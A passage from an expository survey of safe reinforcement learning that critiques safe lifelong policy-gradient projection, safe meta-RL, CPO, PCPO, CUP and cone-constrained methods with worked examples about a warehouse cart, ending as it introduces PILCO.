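the height of $\psi$ at $x$ above the tangent drawn at $y$. Choosing $\psi(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top F x$ gives the Fisher distance from the previous section. Bou Ammar and colleagues start from the divergence of the whole accumulated objective, which would take everything learned so far into account. But computing it means going back over every past round. They therefore replace the latest loss by its tangent at the previous feasible solution. Linear functions contribute nothing to a Bregman divergence, so only the regulariser is left:

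$$D_\psi = \mu_1\|S - \tilde S\|^2 + \mu_2\|L - \tilde L\|^2.$$

This is ordinary squared distance with separate weights for $L$ and $S$. The paper's experiments use a natural-gradient method for the unconstrained step, so the mismatch between step and projection could in principle recur.

Solving for $L$ and $S$ together is hard because the constraint $A_tLs_t \le b_t$ multiplies one unknown by the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. It first rewrites each constraint as $A_tLs_t = b_t - c_t$, where the slack $c_t \ge 0$ measures how far inside its limits a policy lies. It also caps the length of $c_t$ at $c_{\max}$. With $c_{\max} = 1$, the carts' permitted gains form a quarter of a disc with its corner at $(1, 2)$. The cap keeps the parameters bounded, which the proof requires, but it also rules out policies that lie well inside the limits.

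The learner first fixes the coefficients and slacks and finds $X = L^\top L$ with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The solution must satisfy $s_t^\top X s_t = \|A_t^{+}(b_t - c_t)\|^2$ for every task seen so far, where $A_t^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $A_t$. The learner then fixes $L$ and finds the coefficients and slacks with a second-order cone program, a convex problem with limits on the lengths of vectors.

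The semidefinite program is only a relaxation. Knowing $X$ fixes the length of $\alpha_t = Ls_t$ but not its direction, so an $L$ recovered from $X$ can still break the safety limits. The cone program brings every task back within those limits, provided that the patterns in $L$ can produce an approved policy.

The paper also seems to have a sign error. Expanding the divergence gives the term $-2\mu_2\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L^\top L)$, but the paper has a plus sign. With the plus sign, the objective of the semidefinite program increases with the trace of $X$ whatever $\tilde L$ is, so the program picks the smallest permitted $X$ rather than the one closest to the unconstrained solution. The policies still meet their limits after the cone program, but the semidefinite program doesn't compute the projection that the regret theorem applies to.

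### The theorem and its proof

Let $x_j$ be the learner's feasible choice of $L$ and $S$ in round $j$, and $\ell_j$ the loss of that round's task. The theorem assumes Gaussian policies with bounded actions and features, and gives each round's loss the weight $\eta = 1/\sqrt R$. Then for every fixed feasible choice $u$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^R \big(\ell_j(x_j) - \ell_j(u)\big) = O(\sqrt R).$$

According to Bou Ammar and colleagues, the regret of earlier lifelong methods grew in proportion to $R$, so their average loss per round did not approach that of the best fixed choice. These methods included PG-ELLA, a policy-gradient learner that Bou Ammar and others had published a year earlier.

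The proof begins by bounding the gradients. A feasible policy satisfies $\alpha_t = A_t^+(b_t - c_t)$, so its length is at most $B = \max_t\|A_t^+\|(\|b_t\| + c_{\max})$. For trajectories of $M$ steps and action noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this limits the gradient of the loss with respect to $\alpha_t$ to

$$\frac{M}{\sigma^2}\,(u_{\max} + B\,\Phi_{\max})\,\Phi_{\max},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the largest action and $\Phi_{\max}$ the length of the longest feature vector. The eigenvalue bounds on $L$ turn this into a limit on the gradient with respect to $L$ and $S$.

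Next, the proof replaces each loss by its tangent. The vector $f_j$ that defines the tangent has a bounded length, say at most $G$. A standard inequality from online learning then gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \eta\sum_{j=1}^R\|f_j\|^2 + \frac{\psi(u) - \psi(x_1)}{\eta} \;\le\; \eta R G^2 + \frac{D}{\eta},$$

where $D$ is an upper bound on $\psi(u) - \psi(x_1)$. A large $\eta$ makes the learner overreact to each round, which inflates the first term. A small $\eta$ makes it slow to leave its starting point, which inflates the second. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt R$ both grow as $\sqrt R$, and the total is $(G^2 + D)\sqrt R$.

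Regret per round is therefore at most $(G^2 + D)/\sqrt R$. The paper's experiments ran for between 150 and 10,000 rounds, so the bound is about 8% of $G^2 + D$ for the shortest run and 1% for the longest. Halving the bound requires four times as many rounds.

One percent of the constant could still be large. The experiments used trajectories of 150 steps, so if $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor $M/\sigma^2$ alone is 15,000, and $G^2$ contains its square, 225 million. The paper doesn't evaluate the constant or measure regret in its experiments.

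The constant also grows in proportion to the number of different tasks. This is harmless if the learner keeps returning to the same ten tasks, but if every round brings a new one, the bound grows as $R^{3/2}$, which is worse than no learning at all. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for a learner that revisits a limited set of tasks.

### Testing what the theorem proves

The larger difficulty is the loss itself. The aim is to minimise the expected cost of a trajectory. Bou Ammar and colleagues take the logarithm of that cost, apply Jensen's inequality, and arrive at

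$$\ell_t(\alpha) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m}\log\pi_\alpha\big(a_m^{(i)} \mid s_m^{(i)}\big),$$

where $s_m^{(i)}$ and $a_m^{(i)}$ are the state and action at step $m$ of recorded trajectory $i$. The cost of each trajectory has gone into a constant. For a Gaussian policy, what remains is the squared error between the recorded actions and the policy's average actions, and an expensive trajectory counts as much as a cheap one. In the policy gradient, the return weights the vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Without that weight, the vector averages to zero when the data come from the current policy, so the loss gives no indication of which direction is an improvement.

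The regret in the theorem isn't regret in expected cost. This doesn't discredit the learning curves, because the experiments used eNAC, an episodic natural actor-critic that takes costs into account.

The proof also relies on convexity that the problem doesn't have. The tangent to a convex loss lies below it everywhere, so a regret bound for the tangents carries over to the loss. Here the loss is convex in $L$ and in $S$ separately but not in both together. Take one parameter and one coefficient, and suppose the recorded actions fit best at $Ls = 1$. The pairs $(4, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 4)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint gives $Ls \approx 4.5$, which fits worse. If the safety constraint is $Ls \le 1$, the two pairs are feasible and their midpoint isn't, so the feasible set isn't convex either, as the standard inequality requires it to be. The paper acknowledges that the objective isn't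 jointly convex, and its proof assumes linear losses. It therefore bounds regret on a linear approximation to the log-likelihood.

Even without flaws, the theorem would give no guarantee about accidents, because it only compares the learner's loss with that of other choices inside the feasible set. If the limits allowed the overshooting gains $(1, 0.5)$, the cart could achieve low regret and still drive into the walkway.

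### Three simulated systems

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on a mass attached to a spring and damper, a cart balancing a pole, and a simulated quadrotor. They created ten tasks per system by changing physical constants such as masses and inertias. In each round, the learner observed one task through 50 trajectories of 150 steps. They compared the method with PG-ELLA and with eNAC, which did not share knowledge between tasks. To compensate, eNAC received 50 extra trajectories per iteration on the two simpler systems.

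The new method started from better policies and learned faster than both baselines on all three systems. These results come from runs without safety constraints, so they support sharing knowledge across tasks but not the projection, and they don't show how much the constraints reduce performance.

For the constrained tests, the researchers chose the "safe" regions of parameter space themselves. On the mass and the cart-pole, plots of two policy parameters show that the projected learner stayed inside the region, while the baselines could leave it. On the quadrotor, the projected learner had feasible parameters after one observation of the task, while plain eNAC needed 545 and PG-ELLA needed 510.

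Neither baseline had any information about the constraints, so the two large numbers measure how long an unconstrained learner takes to reach the region on its own. A better comparison would have been eNAC with a separate projection for each task. In the tests on the two simpler systems, the learner also saw the same task in every round, so those tests don't show whether an update for one task leaves the others safe.

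In this protocol, "one observation" means a batch of 50 trajectories, which the algorithm collects before it projects. Nothing ensures that the policy that generates this first batch is feasible. By default, the algorithm sets every coefficient to zero for a new task, and for the carts, zero gains violate the limit $\theta_2 \ge 2$. This would be easy to fix, since the learner has the limits from the start and could project before its first run.

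### Later work on safe lifelong and meta-learning

Later researchers have mostly dropped the linearised stand-in and bounded quantities that matter directly. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a single task, controlling a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm keeps the state itself in a safe region with high probability, and its regret grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. They measure regret against the best truncated linear controller, which is a linear rule modified to respect the safe region. This result is much closer to what an engineer would want than the 2015 theorem, but it covers only one task and a system far simpler than a quadrotor.

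Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to a sequence of tasks. They note that reward and cost are typically nonconvex and coupled through the dynamics, so the theory of online convex optimisation doesn't carry over directly. Each of their tasks is a constrained Markov decision process. Within a task, the learner takes $M$ natural-gradient steps, improving the reward when the estimated costs are within their limits and reducing a violated cost otherwise. Between tasks, a second learner adjusts the starting policy and the step size. Averaged over $T$ tasks, the shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit are both at most of order

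$$\left(\frac{T^{-1/2} + \mathcal E_T/T + \hat D^2}{M}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_T$ is the accumulated estimation error, and $\hat D^2$ measures how far, in KL divergence, the tasks' learned policies are from the best common starting policy. This bound improves with more tasks, whereas the 2015 bound worsens.

The bound is weaker on safety. It applies to the policy that the learner returns after $M$ steps, and the policies the learner runs during those steps can exceed the limit. The average is also signed, so a task that ends 10 below its limit can offset one that ends 10 above.

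Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make every intermediate policy feasible. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a starting policy on many tasks and adapt it to a new one with a closed-form update that satisfies the constraints at every step. They report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than earlier methods. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) treats the choice of starting parameters for the next task as a reinforcement learning problem.

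Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the learner knows the new task, which their own method does not require. In a simulator, where accidents do no harm, their method learns a collection of near-optimal policies for sample tasks, plus one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the most promising candidate, discarding the candidate if the observed rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions. With high probability, every policy it runs satisfies the safety constraint, and the number of samples it needs matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In a small grid world with ten test tasks, its regret in true reward was about half that of the best baseline, and all methods stayed within the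 cost limit.

The method works only if some policy is safe on every possible task, with a margin. To achieve 95% confidence in the theorem's guarantee with about ten representative tasks, the formulas also require a first sample of roughly 48 million simulated tasks. "Feasible" again means that the expected cost is within the limit. The mixture picks one of its two policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the limit is 1.5, the cautious policy has a mean cost of 0.5 and the candidate has a mean cost of 20. A mixture with 5% weight on the candidate has a mean cost of 1.475 and meets the limit, yet it runs the dangerous policy in one episode in twenty.

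Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to limits on expected cost for a similar reason. They also argue that adapting the parameters to each task is inefficient, because parameters reflect uncertainty about the task only indirectly. Their learner keeps its parameters fixed on a new task and updates a belief about which task it faces. It estimates the probability of staying safe forever, given the current state and that belief. For example, the same speed and distance can be safe for a cart if its load is probably light but dangerous if the load is probably heavy. When the estimate for a proposed action is too low, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

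On two sets of tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, this learner had almost no violations. A version with a learned penalty on expected cost reduced violations, but not to near zero. Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar and colleagues and of Xu and Zhu because they couldn't get those methods to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of interaction. The theorems of Li and colleagues assume exact beliefs and exact safety values, but the algorithm approximates both with neural networks. The theorems therefore don't guarantee the low violation counts, which were measured in three training runs per task set.

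## Projecting onto a cost limit estimated from data

An engineer can usually specify which outcomes are unacceptable even if she doesn't know which network weights are safe. For the warehouse cart, she can set a limit $h$ on the expected number of control steps the cart spends in the walkway. She doesn't have to know which gains meet the limit, because the learner estimates this from its own trajectories.

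Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They object that the semidefinite program of Bou Ammar and colleagues takes too much computation for deep networks, and that Uchibe and Doya's projection doesn't prevent violations in the first place. Achiam and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works with any kind of policy and keeps every policy it runs within the limit or close to it.

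The learner has only local information about the cost limit. It uses its latest episodes to estimate the current policy's expected cost and the gradient of that cost, which show roughly how far away the limit is and in which direction. But if the cart never enters the walkway in a batch of episodes, both estimates are zero. The limit then has no influence on the next update, which can produce a policy that exceeds it.

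### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Achiam and colleagues discount future costs, weighting a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma < 1$. A cart that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The learner has data from an old policy $\pi$ and wants the cost of a new policy $\pi'$. There is an exact formula for the difference:

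$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\;u\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,u)\big].$$

The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,u)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $u$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The distribution $d^{\pi'}$ describes which states the new policy visits, with less weight on later ones. The learner has no data from $d^{\pi'}$. It can correct for the change in actions by reweighting the recorded ones, but it can't easily correct for the change in states this way.

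Achiam and colleagues replace $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$, which is accurate for very small changes of policy. The resulting estimate leaves out how changes compound. If the cart brakes too weakly for a single step, the old policy makes up for it at the next, but if the new policy brakes too weakly at every step, the cart arrives near the mark at speeds that never occurred in the data.

Their main theorem limits this error. Let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in a state (half the sum of the absolute differences). Then

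$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\;u\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,u)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big],$$

$$\epsilon_C = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,u)]\big|.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts a per-step average into a total, and the other appears because changing an action alters the states that follow. An analogous inequality gives a lower bound on the reward.

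### Constrained Policy Optimization

The learner could use these inequalities to choose updates very safely, by adding the error term to its cost estimate, subtracting the corresponding term from its reward estimate, and picking the best policy that still meets the limit. With exact expectations and a safe starting policy, no update would break the limit or reduce the reward. But the error terms are large when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so the steps could be tiny.

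Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) drops the error terms and uses a trust region instead. It maximises the estimated reward subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must be at most $h$, and the average KL divergence from the current policy must be at most $\delta$. For a network, it simplifies the problem further by treating reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. With $x$ for the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

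$$\text{maximise } g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top x + b \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $a$ the gradient of the expected cost, and $H$ the Fisher matrix. The number $b = J_C(\theta_k) - h$ is the current excess over the limit, so it is negative when the policy has cost to spare. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate $g$, $a$, $b$ and $H$.
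2. If the problem has a solution, compute it. It has the form $x = H^{-1}(g - \nu a)/\lambda$, where $\nu$ acts as a price on cost. CPO computes $\nu$ afresh each time. With one constraint there is a formula for both $\nu$ and $\lambda$.
3. If the problem has no solution, take a recovery step that only reduces cost.
4. Shorten the step until the sample estimates satisfy both conditions.

The problem has no solution when the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region could bring it back. The most that such a step can cut from the linearised cost is $\sqrt{2\delta\,a^\top H^{-1}a}$, so the infeasible case is $b > \sqrt{2\delta\,a^\top H^{-1}a}$. The recovery step makes exactly this cut:

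$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^\top H^{-1}a}}\;H^{-1}a.$$

Achiam and colleagues also add a margin to the cost itself. They train a small network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and they add this probability to the cost. The cart would then incur a cost for approaching the walkway too fast, even if it stopped in time. This makes the cost signal less sparse, although the network still needs some examples of violations in training before it can predict them.

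In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO held the cost close to its limit, and the added margin removed nearly all of the excess. This depended on good gradient estimates. For the more complex robots, one common setting of the advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. Each update also required 50,000 to 100,000 control steps. A real cart with ten control steps per second would have to drive for nearly an hour and a half to collect 50,000 steps.

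### Stepping first and then projecting

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. It then projects the result onto the linearised cost limit:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \tfrac12(\theta - \theta_{k+1/2})^\top L\,(\theta-\theta_{k+1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top(\theta-\theta_k) + b \le 0.$$

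Setting $L = I$ gives ordinary distance, which the paper calls the $L^2$ projection. Setting $L = H$ approximates the KL divergence. The feasible set here is a half-space, so the two steps combine into one formula:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1}g - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\,a^\top H^{-1}g + b}{a^\top L^{-1}a}\right)L^{-1}a, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}.$$

PCPO needs no line search and no separate recovery rule. With several limits, it projects onto each in turn. The paper's projection step omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the predicted change in cost, although the proof includes it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an implementation of the printed version would underestimate a step's effect on cost by a factor of 100.

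In a two-parameter example, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, $g = (1,2)$, $a = (1,1)$, $b = -0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The policy's cost starts 0.09 below the limit. Since $H^{-1}g = (1, 0.5)$ and $g^\top H^{-1}g = 2$, the step length is $\eta = 0.1$ and the reward step moves the parameters by $(0.10, 0.05)$. This raises the linearised cost by 0.15, which puts it 0.06 above the limit.

The $L^2$ projection removes the excess equally from both parameters and ends at $(0.070, 0.020)$. The KL projection subtracts $0.06/1.25 = 0.048$ times $H^{-1}a = (1, 0.25)$ and ends at $(0.052, 0.038)$. It reduces the first parameter more because changing that parameter alters the policy's behaviour less.

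| Update | Change in parameters | Linearised reward gain | Linearised cost change | KL divergence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step alone | (0.100, 0.050) | 0.200 | 0.15 | 0.0100 |
| PCPO, $L^2$ projection | (0.070, 0.020) | 0.110 | 0.09 | 0.0033 |
| PCPO, KL projection | (0.052, 0.038) | 0.128 | 0.09 | 0.0042 |
| CPO | (0.020, 0.070) | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.0100 |

CPO gains the most because it uses the whole trust region, while the projections pull the policy back towards its starting point. The KL projection reaches the same point as CPO would with a trust region of 0.0042. This is because minimising the distance to the natural-gradient step is the same as maximising $g^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2\eta}x^\top Hx$ under the cost limit, and the solution has the same form as CPO's. Raising PCPO's $\delta$ to about 0.068 would take it to CPO's point. PCPO with KL projection is therefore CPO with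 a shorter step for a policy within a single limit, at least in the linearised problem.

The $L^2$ version has a worse problem, the mismatch between step and projection that Thomas and colleagues identified. Suppose the policy has reached the limit, so $b = 0$, and everything else stays the same. The KL update, $(-0.02, 0.02)$, then raises the linearised reward by 0.02, while the $L^2$ update, $(0.025, -0.025)$, lowers it by 0.025.

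Yang and colleagues nevertheless leave the choice open, because the KL projection needs an accurate $H^{-1}a$. Their implementation approximates this vector with ten conjugate gradient iterations, which can be too few when $H$ is badly conditioned.

The two algorithms differ more when the policy is over the limit. CPO's problem can still be feasible there, although Yang and colleagues write that it becomes infeasible whenever $b > 0$. In the example, a step inside the trust region can cut the cost by up to $\sqrt{0.02 \times 1.25} \approx 0.158$, so CPO can solve its problem at $b = 0.1$. At $b = 0.2$ it can't, and the recovery step moves the parameters by about $(-0.126, -0.032)$. The policy stays 0.042 over the limit and loses 0.19 in reward.

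PCPO with KL projection moves by $(-0.18, -0.02)$ from the same point. This step meets the linearised limit in one update and lowers the reward by 0.22. But its KL divergence is 0.017, well above the trust-region limit of 0.01, and the linear estimate of cost is less reliable that far from the current policy.

### How far one update can exceed the limit

Both algorithms have the same worst-case guarantee. If the current policy meets the limit, the next one satisfies

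$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is defined like $\epsilon_C$ but for reward. For CPO this follows almost at once from the earlier inequality. The algorithm keeps the estimated cost at or below $h$, so only the error term can push the true cost over. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and the trust region keeps the average KL divergence below $\delta$.

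For PCPO, Yang and colleagues first have to show that the projection leaves the policy inside the trust region. They use a version of Pythagoras's theorem for KL divergence. If the current policy $\pi_k$ lies in a closed convex set and $\pi_{k+1}$ is the KL projection of $\pi_{k+1/2}$ onto that set, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_{k+1/2}).$$

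The projected policy is therefore no further from $\pi_k$ than the intermediate policy was. But KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the trust region limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi_k)$, which has the policies in the opposite order. The proof relies on the two divergences being nearly equal for small steps.

The convexity assumption is also only partly realistic. The estimated cost is linear in the action probabilities, so the limit defines a convex set among all possible policies, but the policies that a given neural network can represent don't generally form one. Both assumptions hold exactly in the linearised problem that PCPO solves, but at best approximately for the networks that run on the machine. The theorem also doesn't account for sampling error.

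The size of the bound is a larger concern. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the allowed excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.0002}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon_C \approx 140\,\epsilon_C.$$

If $\epsilon_C = 1$, the next policy may exceed its limit by up to 140. When each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so every policy satisfies the theorem's bound. If $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the allowed excess is 1.4. This is tolerable when the limit is 25, but not when it is 0.05, the limit that guaranteed whole-episode safety with $q_{\min} = 0.95$. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which raises the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ from 140 to about 5,600.

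The bound on the excess depends on $\epsilon_C$, the largest expected change in future cost from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy. It is small if no single action changes future cost much, or if the new policy acts almost like the old one in every state. For example, if the KL divergence between the policies is at most 0.0001 in every state and no action changes the future cost by more than 1, then $\epsilon_C$ is at most 0.014 and the excess is at most 2.

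The trust region doesn't ensure this, because it limits only the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. The new policy can act very differently in a rare state, such as a fast approach just short of the walkway, and that one state then determines $\epsilon_C$. $\epsilon_C$ can also exceed 1, since a single late braking command can lead to dozens of steps in the walkway. The learner can't measure $\epsilon_C$ in advance, because that requires the cost advantage in states it has never seen.

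If the current policy is over the limit, Yang and colleagues' second theorem replaces $\delta$ in both bounds with

$$\delta + \frac{b^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1}a}.$$

The extra term is the KL divergence from moving the policy straight back to the limit. In the example with $b = 0.2$, it raises $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.026, and the guarantee gets weaker the further the policy is past the limit.

The reward bound in this second theorem can't hold in general. At $\gamma = 0$, where only the immediate step counts, it implies that returning to the limit never reduces reward, which is false for a policy that earns its reward by incurring cost. The proof leaves out the estimated change in reward. This is valid when the policy starts within the limit, because the change is then non-negative, but the change can be negative when the policy starts outside, as in the example, where it was $-0.22$. With $\gamma$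 close to 1, the bound is usually so loose that the mistake makes no difference.

For tasks that never end, the natural measure is the long-run average cost per step. The bound is useless for these tasks because it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even after conversion to an average. *ACPO* (2023) derives a different bound for this case, which depends on how well the Markov chain of visited states mixes.

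### Adding a margin for distance

A different group, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, criticise both algorithms for replacing a nonconvex problem with a convex one without any theory of the resulting error. They also want to avoid using the inverse Fisher matrix. Their algorithm, CUP, takes a reward step and then projects, as PCPO does, but changes what each step computes.

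The reward step has no trust region. It maximises the estimated reward minus $\alpha_k$ times the square root of the average KL divergence. The projection then looks for the policy closest to the result that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\mathrm{GAE}}\big] + \beta_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)\big]} \le h.$$

The last term on the left is a safety margin that grows as the new policy moves away from the one that collected the data. It resembles the error term that CPO dropped, except that the user picks its weight $\beta_k$. GAE is generalised advantage estimation, a standard way of blending short and long look-aheads to reduce noise. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the blend, and $\tilde\gamma = \gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ is the discount factor adjusted for $\lambda$. CPO's theory didn't cover GAE, although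 its experiments used it.

CUP solves the projection without linearising the constraint. It takes gradient steps that reduce the sum of the distance to the intermediate policy and $\nu$ times the excess cost, and it raises $\nu$ while the cost is over the limit. The learner carries $\nu$ over from one update to the next, so the projection is only approximate, and $\nu$ behaves much like the multiplier in a penalty method.

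The accompanying theorem adds little assurance because, for $\lambda > 0$, its bound grows with the number of states. For a problem with a thousand states and $\gamma = 0.99$, a factor in the bound is about 47 times larger at $\lambda = 0.95$ than at $\lambda = 0$. For a cart, whose position and speed are continuous, the bound is infinite.

The theorem also seems to treat the margin incorrectly. Its bound on the excess is proportional to $\beta_k$, so $\beta_k = 0$ would rule out any excess. But with $\beta_k = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$, the constraint has no margin and is the same as CPO's, and CPO's policies can exceed their limits. A larger margin should reduce the possible excess.

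The evidence for CUP is therefore mainly experimental. In five simulated locomotion tasks, CUP's average cost over the last 500 iterations was within the limit in all five, while CPO's was within the limit in two.

### Reducing the risk of ever becoming unsafe

A limit on expected cost doesn't show whether a violation is already unavoidable from a particular state, as it is when the cart is at full speed just short of the walkway. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, learn a measure of risk that reflects this. They assume deterministic dynamics and constraints on the state, such as a line that the cart must not cross.

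Each state gets an unsafety score $z(s)$, which is 0 if the state meets all the constraints and rises towards 1 as the violation gets worse. The long-run risk of a state under policy $\pi$ is then

$$\rho(s) = z(s) + \gamma\,(1 - z(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $z$ could only be 0 or 1 and the policy were deterministic, $\rho$ would equal $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cart that will enter the walkway in 10 steps has a risk of 0.90, and one that will enter it in 100 steps has a risk of 0.37. The learner can thus detect danger well before the cost arrives. Hao and colleagues prove that $\rho(s) = 0$ exactly when the policy stays safe forever from $s$. Their software uses a smooth approximation of $z$ that never quite reaches zero, so in practice a small positive value has to serve as the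 boundary.

The policy update is a gradient projection in Rosen's sense, because it corrects the direction of a step and not the point where the step ends. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the return and $g_\rho$ the direction that reduces the average risk over starting states fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the learner removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_R^+ = g_R - \frac{g_R^\top g_\rho}{\|g_\rho\|^2}\,g_\rho, \qquad g_\rho^+ = g_\rho - \frac{g_R^\top g_\rho}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R.$$

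It then adds the two corrected directions with positive weights. All such combinations form the "safety cone" in the paper's title. With $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_\rho = (-1, 1)$, the corrected directions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. The paper's weights, which prevent the longer gradient from dominating, give the update direction $(0.29, 0.71)$, which improves both objectives. Adding the original gradients would give $(0, 1)$, which reduces the risk but leaves the return unchanged to first order.

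The main theorem covers updates where the two gradients conflict but don't point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are exact and change smoothly, and the step size is below a fixed threshold, every such update strictly increases the return and strictly reduces the average risk. The threshold doesn't depend on how sharply the gradients conflict. Under a further condition on the risk gradient, the algorithm brings the risk within a chosen tolerance of its minimum in a finite number of updates and keeps it there.

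This guarantees progress, but the early policies can still be dangerous. Later policies may be dangerous too, because the lowest achievable risk may not be zero and the tolerance allows some accidents. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average risk of 0.05 could mean that about one cart in seven enters the walkway after 100 steps. Assuming deterministic dynamics also rules out random changes in the floor, unless the state includes them.

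Hao and colleagues' first test resembles the cart problem: a vehicle approaching an obstacle has to brake in time while minimizing a cost that penalizes hard or jerky braking. After 1,600 updates, their policy stopped safely from all 15 starting states at a cost that was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but at a cost 39% above the optimum. CUP failed from at least one starting state.

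On four simulated navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the cone method's violation rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.9%, compared with 4.8% to 50% for CPO. Part of this gap arises because CPO limits average cost, which permits some violations. The cone method had a lower return than CPO on one task, scoring 13.9 to CPO's 17.7 with a simulated racing car. All these runs used sampled gradients and a neural network's estimate of risk, neither of which the theorem covers.

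## Forecasting the risk of a policy with a Gaussian-process model

A learner that estimates its cost limit from recorded episodes can discover a danger only by encountering it. Measuring the risk of even one policy this way is slow. To be 95% confident that the warehouse cart stays out of the walkway on at least 90% of trips, an engineer needs 29 trips in a row without an accident, and the result applies to only one setting of the gains.

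Polymenakos and colleagues want the learner to predict a policy's risk before running it, and to run only the policies that look safe enough. Their algorithm, SafePen, extends PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), which learns a model of the machine and improves its policy mostly inside that model. In the main test of SafePen, each learning run was limited to 15 episodes.

### How PILCO learns from a few trials

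Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, set out to learn control tasks from scratch with very little data. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Drive the machine with random commands and record what happens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the recorded transitions.
3. Use the model to forecast an episode under the current parameters $\theta$, and compute the expected total cost.
4. Compute the gradient of that cost, change $\theta$, and go back to step 3 until the cost stops falling.
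5. Run the resulting policy on the machine, add the new data, and go back to step 2.

For the cart, the inputs from each transition are the distance, the speed and the commanded acceleration. One Gaussian process predicts the change in distance over one control step, and another predicts the change in speed.

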